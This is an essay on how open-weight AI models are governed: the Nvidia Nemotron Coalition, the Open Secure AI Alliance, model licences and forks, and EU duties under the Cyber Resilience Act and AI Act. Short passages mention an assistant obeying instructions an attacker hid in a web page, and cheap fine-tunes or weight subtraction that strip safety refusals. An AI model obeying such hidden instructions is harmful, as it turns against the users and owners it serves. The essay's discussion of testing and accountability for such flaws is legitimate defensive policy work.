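Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition on 16 March 2026. Its eight members were Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Sarvam, Black Forest Labs, Reflection AI, Perplexity, Cursor and LangChain. In the announcement, Nvidia (2026) said it would develop a base model with Mistral, train it on Nvidia's cloud and publish it. The model would be the basis for the Nemotron 4 family. Other members would contribute data, tests and expertise, mostly for post-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, promised test data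 and requirements drawn from real use, and LangChain promised to help the model use tools reliably.

Four more companies joined in June. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* names them as H Company, Naver Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. Nvidia has since added cybersecurity companies.

The coalition has not yet released its first joint model. Nvidia published a large model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 4 June 2026, but its model card (Nvidia, 2026) lists Nvidia as the developer and dates the work from December 2025 to April 2026, so the project began about three months before Nvidia announced the coalition. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia said that Nemotron 4 Super, built with the coalition's data and expertise, would be the first of the new family and would arrive in early 2027. Mistral and Nvidia don't appear to have published their base model separately.

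Members have been more specific about their own contributions. Prime Intellect (2026) offers the coalition more than 2,500 training environments from over 400 contributors. An environment is a program that gives a model a task, lets it act and scores the result. For example, it might have the model repair a faulty program and then run tests on the repair. The company says it will publish everything it contributes under open licences at the same time as the Nemotron models, and it invites anyone who builds environments to add to the collection.

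Contributing an environment is one of the most promising ways for an outsider to take part in a large company's training run. A reviewer can read the environment, run it and check whether the scoring is fair, much as a maintainer would review a software patch. If a later model trains on the same environment, the contribution isn't lost when the old checkpoint goes out of use. The environment's effect on a model will be unclear until someone trains with it. Prime Intellect doesn't say how Nvidia will choose among the environments or whether contributors will have any part in the choice.

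It is still unclear who makes the decisions. Nvidia's launch announcement describes no board, vote or committee, and neither does Prime Intellect's account of joining. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that the company would take "a leading role in training", so Mistral may have considerable influence over the base model. The members may also have private agreements, but Nvidia has publicly promised them a chance to contribute, not the power to overrule it. The announcement's legal notice leaves the release and timing of Nvidia's products to the company's "sole discretion". That is consistent with Nvidia keeping control, but such notices are routine and reveal little about how the members work together.

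Nvidia says on its research site that Nemotron is meant to help the company build its own future systems and to contribute to openly developed AI. Turing Post interprets the coalition as an attempt to have open development happen on Nvidia's chips and tools. Many companies similarly contributed to OpenStack to make their existing products work better, and others still benefited from their code. Coalition members can likewise expect a base model that suits their needs better, and they remain free to develop their own models. Their position would be weaker if their interests diverged from Nvidia's, for example over making the model run equally well on a competitor's chips.

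### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia did give up formal leadership of another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which it launched on 27 July 2026 with Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia wrote that members would use open technology to fix and disclose security flaws. Nvidia's first contribution was NOOA, the framework for testing AI agents that the Linux Foundation praised.

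About five weeks later, Nvidia handed responsibility for the alliance to the Linux Foundation. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* dates the move to 2 September, while the Linux Foundation's press release (2026) is dated 14 September. The foundation had been a neutral partner in the alliance from the start. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the transfer as formalising that role.

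A neutral foundation can reduce two worries about company control, and it doesn't need a cluster of chips to do so. A cloud company may hesitate to share details of a security flaw with an alliance that its chip supplier runs, especially if that supplier also publishes competing models. A maker of security software may want some assurance that a shared tool won't come to favour Nvidia's hardware.

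But the early move is only a weak test of whether a company will give up control of something valuable. Meta had led PyTorch for years and depended on it when it handed the project over, whereas the alliance was a few weeks old and had little established work for Nvidia to lose control of. Moving early could still help, because other companies can take part in shaping how the alliance works before Nvidia's staff dominate the work. PyTorch's history suggests that much will depend on who employs the maintainers, whatever the foundation's formal rules.

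The alliance also lacks some companies whose participation would be useful. Its members include Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral, but The Stack reported at the time of the move that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. Both had helped found the Agentic AI Foundation nine months earlier, so they don't object to shared governance in general.

Shared control of security tools could improve several models at once. If members agree on a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in a web page, developers can run it on Nemotron, Qwen or a private fine-tune. The alliance can publish the test, correct it and add new cases. It can't require a developer to fix a model that fails, because Nvidia transferred the alliance but kept Nemotron.

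### Whether any leading model is under neutral control

To control a model, a foundation would need the means to train a successor and the authority to decide what that successor should be like. Otherwise the original company would still determine the model's future.

No developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have handed control of it to a neutral body. Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Amazon each control their own models, and Nvidia controls Nemotron. Donating weights alone would change little, because if a licence lets anyone copy and modify a model, a foundation can already download it without asking. The donation might add only the model's name and some public trust.

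The closest example is RWKV, a much smaller open language-model project hosted by LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation. Linåker and colleagues cite it as a case of neutral, collective ownership, although they did not interview its developers. RWKV shows that a foundation can host a model project, but it isn't among the leading models, and hosting a project is a smaller commitment than paying for its training runs.

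Public and non-profit research institutes are another alternative to company control. Ai2 publishes the data and code for OLMo, so others could continue the work, and a Swiss public supercomputing centre played a crucial part in developing the open model Apertus. An institute may have no commercial reason to favour one user over another, but its own staff normally decide what to train, so independence from companies doesn't mean that control is shared. Linåker and colleagues also point out that institutes depend on donors and partners, who gain some informal power over the work.

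### Computing costs and shared control

There are good reasons to think the cost of computing makes central control unavoidable. A large training run uses one design and one mixture of data at a time, and contributors can't each try a different version at full scale. Someone has to decide what to run, stop it if it goes wrong and account for the money. Whoever owns the chips can also withdraw them. BigScience had more participants than most companies could assemble, but a single company still had the final say. Matt Garman's remark about not giving away something that cost billions suggests that investors would be reluctant to let outsiders vote on such a project.

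These reasons support having one decision-maker during a training run, but they don't show that it has to be a company. Linux has a single person at the top, and PyTorch has a lead maintainer, even though many companies contribute to both. Several organisations could fund a training run together, agree on its aims and appoint a technical leader to carry it out. They could review that leader's decisions between runs, when changing direction is easier.

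OpenGPT-X is the best evidence in the interviews that such an arrangement can work. Its ten partners agreed on their duties and trained Teuken-7B, a model for the 24 official languages of the European Union, using about 800,000 chip-hours of publicly funded computing. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would be about $1.6 million, excluding the cost of experiments. However, the project was grant-funded and modest in scale. A leading model would need far more money and a stronger guarantee that no partner would leave halfway through.

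Supercomputing centres also have reasons to take part. Linåker and colleagues found that national and institutional centres look for partners with large models to train, because such work tests their machines and shows what they can do. Norway's National Library found that its neutrality also helped, because competing organisations were willing to work together through it. A public centre and a neutral host could therefore provide two of the things a shared model needs, computing power and a place where competitors can work together.

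Continued support is harder to provide, because a grant for one model pays for a single training run, while stewardship means correcting that model and training the next one. Founding members of a shared project would have to commit computing power for several years and agree on what happens if one of them withdraws. Companies already make long commitments to software foundations, but mostly as fees and salaries, which cost much less than a leading training run. If a large member left, the others could keep its past contributions but would have to replace its chips before training again.

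Pooled computing could support shared control, but only if the members also share the right to decide how to use it. The Nemotron Coalition pools data and expertise from many companies but trains on one company's cloud. If several members supplied the chips, each of them would have more bargaining power, because no single member could stop the next run by leaving. The coalition would also be slower and harder to run, since training across separate data centres is difficult and the members would have to agree on hardware. Companies have accepted comparable inconvenience in Linux for decades, but there each company can test its own changes cheaply before asking the others to accept them.

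## Licences, changes of terms and legal duties

A company that trains a model alone usually writes the licence alone too. The licence shows what control the company hopes to keep over weights that anyone can copy, but it seldom commits the company to maintaining them. Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW, two of the most permissive licences in use, both provide the material "as is", without any warranty. Users who want to know what a developer owes them have to look to legislation, and the most relevant rules are in the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act.

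### What the licences allow

Apache 2.0, a standard licence for open-source software, is a useful baseline. It lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the work, whatever their size or purpose. People who redistribute it must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed.

The terms of other open-weight models differ mainly in when users must display the model's name and when they need the developer's permission.

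| Model | Who must display the model's name | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Anyone who distributes it or a product that contains it | Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released it |
| Kimi K2 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | The same | Companies that sell access to models and have over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months |
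| Qwen3.8-Max | The same | Model-hosting services and coding assistants with over $50 million in annual revenue |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) | Nobody | Nobody |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (OpenMDW-1.1) | Nobody | Nobody |

Meta's threshold of 700 million users was so high that it affected only a few of its largest competitors. Meta also applied the test once, on the release date, so a start-up that later grows past the threshold doesn't need permission. Other terms affect more companies. Anyone who publishes a derivative of Llama 4 must begin its name with "Llama", and a separate policy forbids uses such as weapons development. The policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the EU, though people there may use products that contain them. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* lists a ban on training competing models with Llama. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had that ban, but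 from version 3.1 Meta allowed such training if the new model took the Llama name.

Moonshot's terms have become stricter with each generation. The K2 licence added only a naming rule to the permissive MIT licence, while the K3 licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Under the K3 text on Hugging Face, the combined revenue of a company and all its affiliates counts towards the $20 million threshold. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models has already passed it.

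The clause hasn't stopped other companies from hosting K3. Willison found seven providers offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own prices. Agreements with hosts could give Moonshot an income from copies run on other companies' computers, which might help pay for maintenance. However, the licence terms Willison quotes require the host to pay or negotiate without committing Moonshot to any maintenance in return.

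Alibaba released its small Qwen3.8 model, with 27 billion weights, under Apache 2.0 but put licensing limits on the larger Max model. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the downloadable version of Max also lacks image input and the million-token context window, while the small model comes with all its features. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets the small model as a way to attract customers, some of whom will later outgrow it and pay for Max. Companies that give away a basic program and sell a fuller one do much the same, except that users of an open-source program can add the missing features themselves.

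Developers may not be able to enforce their licences in full. Copyright protects creative works, but Michael Dolan, who runs legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". RedMonk notes that courts haven't settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a developer would have to rely on other rights or on the licence as a contract. A contract binds the people who accept it, so someone who gets the weights from an unofficial copy might not be bound.

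Even a valid restriction is hard to enforce against someone who runs the model in private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited. A revenue threshold is easier to enforce, because a company that sells access to a model has to advertise it.

### The Open Source AI Definition

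The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a system must be available for anyone to use for any purpose without asking permission, study, modify, and share with or without changes. The definition also requires access to what the OSI calls the preferred form for making modifications. For a trained model, this means the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

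The developer doesn't always have to publish the training data itself. TechTarget reports that an earlier proposal called for this, but the final version accepts detailed documentation where a developer cannot share the data. Dolan defends some flexibility because many developers have no right to redistribute what they trained on. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that strong arguments remain for treating training data as the equivalent of source code. The stricter view has the better case for stewardship because, while a description may be enough to build a similar model, tracing a particular fault to its cause requires the data itself.

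Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max fail the first condition because some users have to ask permission. A permissive licence alone doesn't make a model open. Choksi and colleagues found that Pythia, OLMo, Grok and Mixtral all use Apache 2.0, but they class only Pythia and OLMo as open, because of what the developers of Grok and Mixtral withheld. In a software project the licence normally comes with the source code, so people who have permission to modify a program usually have the means to do it.

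Very few developers meet the definition of open-source AI. TechTarget reports that RedMonk's Stephen O'Grady surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and counted 40 that were not closed, none of which qualified. Half of the 40 had open weights, and the other half fell into a more restrictive category called "weights available". Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 open-weight and never open source.

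### OpenMDW's application to the OSI

Software licences fit models awkwardly because a release can contain code, data, documents and weights, each with a different legal status. The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation wrote OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, to cover them all in one licence. It grants copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in whatever the developer chooses to publish. It places no limits on what users do with a model's outputs and doesn't require them to share their changes. It doesn't require developers to publish any particular component, so they can release weights alone under OpenMDW without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

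In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted OpenMDW-1.1 to the OSI on 13 August 2026, explaining that academic researchers had found it confusing to choose a separate licence for each part of a release. The main dispute has been over what happens when a user sues. Under Apache 2.0, someone who sues over patents in the work loses the patent rights that the licence gave them. Under OpenMDW-1.1, someone who sues over patents or copyright in the model materials loses every right under the licence, unless they are responding to a suit against them.

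Richard Fontana's message in *For Approval* describes a hypothetical programmer who finds that a model has produced code that seems to copy their own, which was in its training data. If the programmer sues the model's provider, a clause in the licence could end their right to use the model and any code released with it. Fontana didn't claim to know whether this was acceptable, but could think of no OSI-approved licence like it. The clause protects developers from users who would sue them while relying on their work. But it also discourages people whose work went into the model from suing, even though they never agreed to that exchange.

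The OSI has to judge the licence, like other AI licences, against both its software definition and its AI definition, according to a participant quoted by Fontana (2026) in *For Approval*. The Open Source Initiative's *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), a newsletter from 16 September, says the OSI had encouraged the application and expected the process to be "messy". The OSI had not announced a decision by then, and it does not appear to have approved the licence since. RedMonk counted more than 90 messages in the discussion and thought that concerns about the lawsuit clause and the licence's definitions might still prevent approval.

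Developers can use OpenMDW without the OSI's approval. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 groups of models from 12 publishers at the end of August. Nvidia published 30 of the 48, so adoption still depends heavily on one company. Fontana told TechTarget that Apache 2.0 already works for weights and saw no compelling reason to switch. OpenMDW's clearest advantage is over custom licences like the one Nvidia used before, which every customer's lawyers had to read from the beginning.

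Correcting a licence is also harder after release. During the review, the Linux Foundation considered clarifying an ambiguous sentence and pointed out in *For Approval* that a revision wouldn't reach models already in use, because they "keep the license text they shipped with". The same rule protects users when a company wants to make its terms stricter.

### Terraform, Redis and their forks

In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a program that companies use to set up cloud servers from written instructions. Earlier versions had an open-source licence. The new licence still let people read and modify the code but barred them from using it to compete with HashiCorp's products. HashiCorp did not need each outside contributor's permission, because contributors had signed an agreement that gave the company broad rights over their work.

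Several companies had built businesses on Terraform and stood to lose them. They copied the last open-source code, and within weeks the Linux Foundation was hosting the fork under the name OpenTofu. Spacelift, env0, Harness and Scalr pledged to pay for 18 full-time developers for at least five years. OpenTofu's first stable version came out in January 2024. A later version added encryption for the files that record a customer's systems, a feature Terraform users had requested for years. HashiCorp, now owned by IBM, has continued to develop Terraform.

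Redis, a program many websites use to retrieve data quickly, followed a similar course. In March 2024 its owner replaced a permissive licence with two that restricted cloud companies. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork, Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Two former Redis maintainers, Madelyn Olson of Amazon and Zhao Zhao of Alibaba, took their knowledge of the code to Valkey. In May 2025 Redis's owner added an open-source licence, the AGPL, as an option for new versions. Users had a working alternative by then, though the owner didn't name the fork as the only reason for the change.

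Both forks started with a complete program, people who understood it and companies with a commercial reason to pay those people. The right to fork is of little use without such people and companies, as the abandoned OpenStack project Quark showed. Because the forks had both, as well as the code, they kept supplying existing users with new versions, and Redis's owner gained a competitor that started with the same code.

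A company finds it harder to change terms when many people own the work. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has contributors from many companies who keep the rights to their own code. *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) reports that new contributions have come under an Apache licence since 2019, but that the project was still finishing moving its older code to that licence in November 2026. This slowness protects contributors from a quick change of terms by any one company. Open-weight models rarely offer that protection, because the weights usually come from one company's training run, and that company needs nobody's consent to license its next model differently.

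### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Model developers tend to change their terms when they release a new model. RedMonk's standard example is OpenAI, which eventually published GPT-2's weights, kept GPT-3 closed and then released gpt-oss. Meta built its reputation in open models on Llama, but in spring 2026 it announced Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model that was "not suitable for open sourcing".

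In August Meta promised to release Muse Glimmer, a smaller model trained on Spark's outputs, under Apache 2.0, a more permissive licence than any Llama model had. It had also promised to open Spark's weights. When RedMonk published its analysis, after the middle of August, Meta had not released the weights of either model. Users can't use a model under its announced licence until the weights are available, and unlike HashiCorp's users, they had no earlier version of Muse to copy.

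Meta's change of policy didn't cancel the licences for models it had already released, so people can keep running and fine-tuning Llama 4 as long as they follow its licence terms. A well-equipped company can also build new models from old weights. In 2025, Nvidia compressed and retrained Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model to produce a smaller reasoning model.

A group that wanted to develop a successor to Llama would be in a much weaker position than OpenTofu's founders were. Llama's licence covers the weights Meta published, but not the training data, the internal tools or the experiments Meta used to find out which methods worked. The licence also can't transfer Meta's chips or researchers.

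Training a large model also costs far more than maintaining a software fork. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, the final training run alone would cost about $62 million. If a developer costs $200,000 a year, that would fund OpenTofu's 18 pledged developers for about 17 years. A company that can afford to train such a model has little reason to spend the money on continuing someone else's. Nvidia, for instance, built its later Nemotron 3 models on base models it had trained itself.

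Old weights can therefore protect existing users from a change of terms, but they put less pressure on the developer than a software fork does. Meta's users can keep using Llama instead of moving to Muse, but they can't supply one another with steadily improving versions of it.

### Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of software and connected devices. It makes the manufacturer of a commercial product responsible for fixing security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Because open-source projects often supply parts of such products without selling anything, the Act creates a role with lighter duties for organisations that support them.

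Article 3 defines an "open-source software steward" as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to support the development of particular open-source products in a sustained and systematic way. The products must be intended for commercial activities, and the steward must ensure that they remain viable. A foundation is the obvious example. A company can also be the steward of a program that it publishes in the course of business but doesn't sell.

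Article 24 requires a steward to have a documented security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and to cooperate with the authorities when they ask. To the extent that it helps develop the software, the steward must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must also report serious security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines.

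Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Article 24 and most of the rest of the Act apply from 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. The Act makes the open-source custom of sending fixes upstream a legal duty for companies that sell products.

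The steward role fits open-weight models poorly. The Act defines open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Weights without training code or data hardly meet that definition, and a licence like Kimi K3's creates a further problem. A foundation that supports PyTorch or vLLM could well be a steward, while a company that publishes only weights probably could not. A fully open model such as OLMo fits the definition better, though the definition was written with programs in mind.

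A manufacturer that builds an open-weight model into a product is still responsible for the product's security. If a device's assistant obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, the manufacturer may have to deal with the flaw during the support period, even if the model's developer no longer works on it. The manufacturer could filter the input, limit what the assistant can do or replace the model. Reporting the flaw to the developer would be useful only if the developer still intended to train that model further.

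### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act regulates models more directly. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to a "provider", which usually means the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the model is free. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Under them, offering a model for download from a public repository counts as placing it on the market.

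The EU AI Act has an exemption for open-source models, but it does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
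| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it sets limits by number of users or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, so a company that keeps this kind of control over its model has more paperwork to do. The terms of Llama 4, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max appear to disqualify them. Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW should be acceptable if the developer also publishes the required information.

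Under the exemption, the developer of an open-source model doesn't have to prepare information about the model's limits for companies that build on it, though they may need it as much as a closed model's customers do. The exemption rests on the assumption that users can learn from the open release what the documentation would have told them. That is reasonable for OLMo, whose data and code are public, but much less so for a model released as weights with a short description.

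These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep the required documentation up to date, but the Act sets no support period for weights. The Act's nearest equivalent to a maintenance duty is the requirement to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, which covers only the most powerful models.

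The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users. This emphasis is sensible because a developer can't recall the weights, but it doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody else has changed them.

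### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses one third as much computing power as the original training.

For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations,

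threshold = (3 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 10²⁴ operations

A modifier who used more than this would normally become a provider. Their duties, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data, would cover only the modification. The original model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Act wouldn't presume it had systemic risk.

A common estimate shows how much training this allows. Each token of training text takes about six operations for every weight in the model:

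operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 50 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all its weights on 10 million tokens, enough for several thousand long conversations, would take 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a millionth of the original training compute and about 0.0003% of the threshold. A modifier would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

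An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish the small fine-tune in about two hours, but would take 79 years to reach the threshold. Almost everyone who fine-tunes a model of this size will stay below it.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing the original training took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for a model without systemic risk at one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations. In this example, that is one thirtieth of the normal threshold. A developer that publishes how much computing it used can therefore spare some downstream companies a provider's duties. Even the lower threshold is about 11,000 times the computing used for the small fine-tune.

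### Who answers for a small fine-tune

This two-hour fine-tune could weaken the model's refusals, as ordinary training on harmless data sometimes does. Whoever made the fine-tune is unlikely to count as the provider of a general-purpose model. The original developer's duties apply to the model it released. If that model has no systemic risk, the developer had no duty under the Act to test for dangerous misuse or to check how easily a fine-tune could remove its safeguards.

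Computing power is a poor measure of such a change. Safety training takes little computing compared with pre-training, so undoing it can take little as well. Subtracting a safety difference from the weights requires no training at all. The threshold is better at identifying people who have added so much capability that they have almost made a new model. It also spares the makers of many thousands of harmless derivatives from producing documents that few people would read.

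The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could depart from it. If a small fine-tune made a model with systemic risk much more dangerous, the Commission could argue that whoever did the fine-tuning had significantly changed the risk. They could reply that the guidelines had led them to expect no such duties. Until the Commission or a court decides a case like this, people who make small changes to powerful models can't be certain whether they have these duties.

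Other rules depend on what people do with the model. A company that offers a chatbot under its own name is the provider of an AI system, even if it isn't the provider of the model inside. For an ordinary chatbot, the AI Act requires little more than telling users that they are talking to a machine. But the Act classes assessing whether people can repay a loan as a high-risk use, and it requires risk management, testing and human oversight for such systems, however little computing the fine-tuning took. A company that fine-tuned a model for loan decisions and sold it to banks would be the natural party to hold responsible for unfair results, and is also best placed to test for them.

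A person harmed by a faulty model may also be able to claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't compensate a business for a cyberattack.

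These rules leave a gap when someone publishes a weakened derivative for free and has no business connected with it. The publisher may have no duty to test the model, and the people who download it may be impossible to identify. A company that uses the derivative in a product becomes responsible for that product. If a criminal uses it, ordinary criminal law applies to the criminal, but the derivative's maker and the original developer may have broken no rule on AI models.

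A narrower duty could fill part of this gap without making every hobbyist a provider. Anyone who publishes a derivative could be required to run a standard set of safety tests on it and on the original, then publish both results. For a small model, this might take less time than the fine-tuning did, and hosting sites could automate it. Developers who weaken safeguards without noticing would find out, as would companies about to build on their models. The duty wouldn't stop the much smaller group who remove safeguards deliberately.
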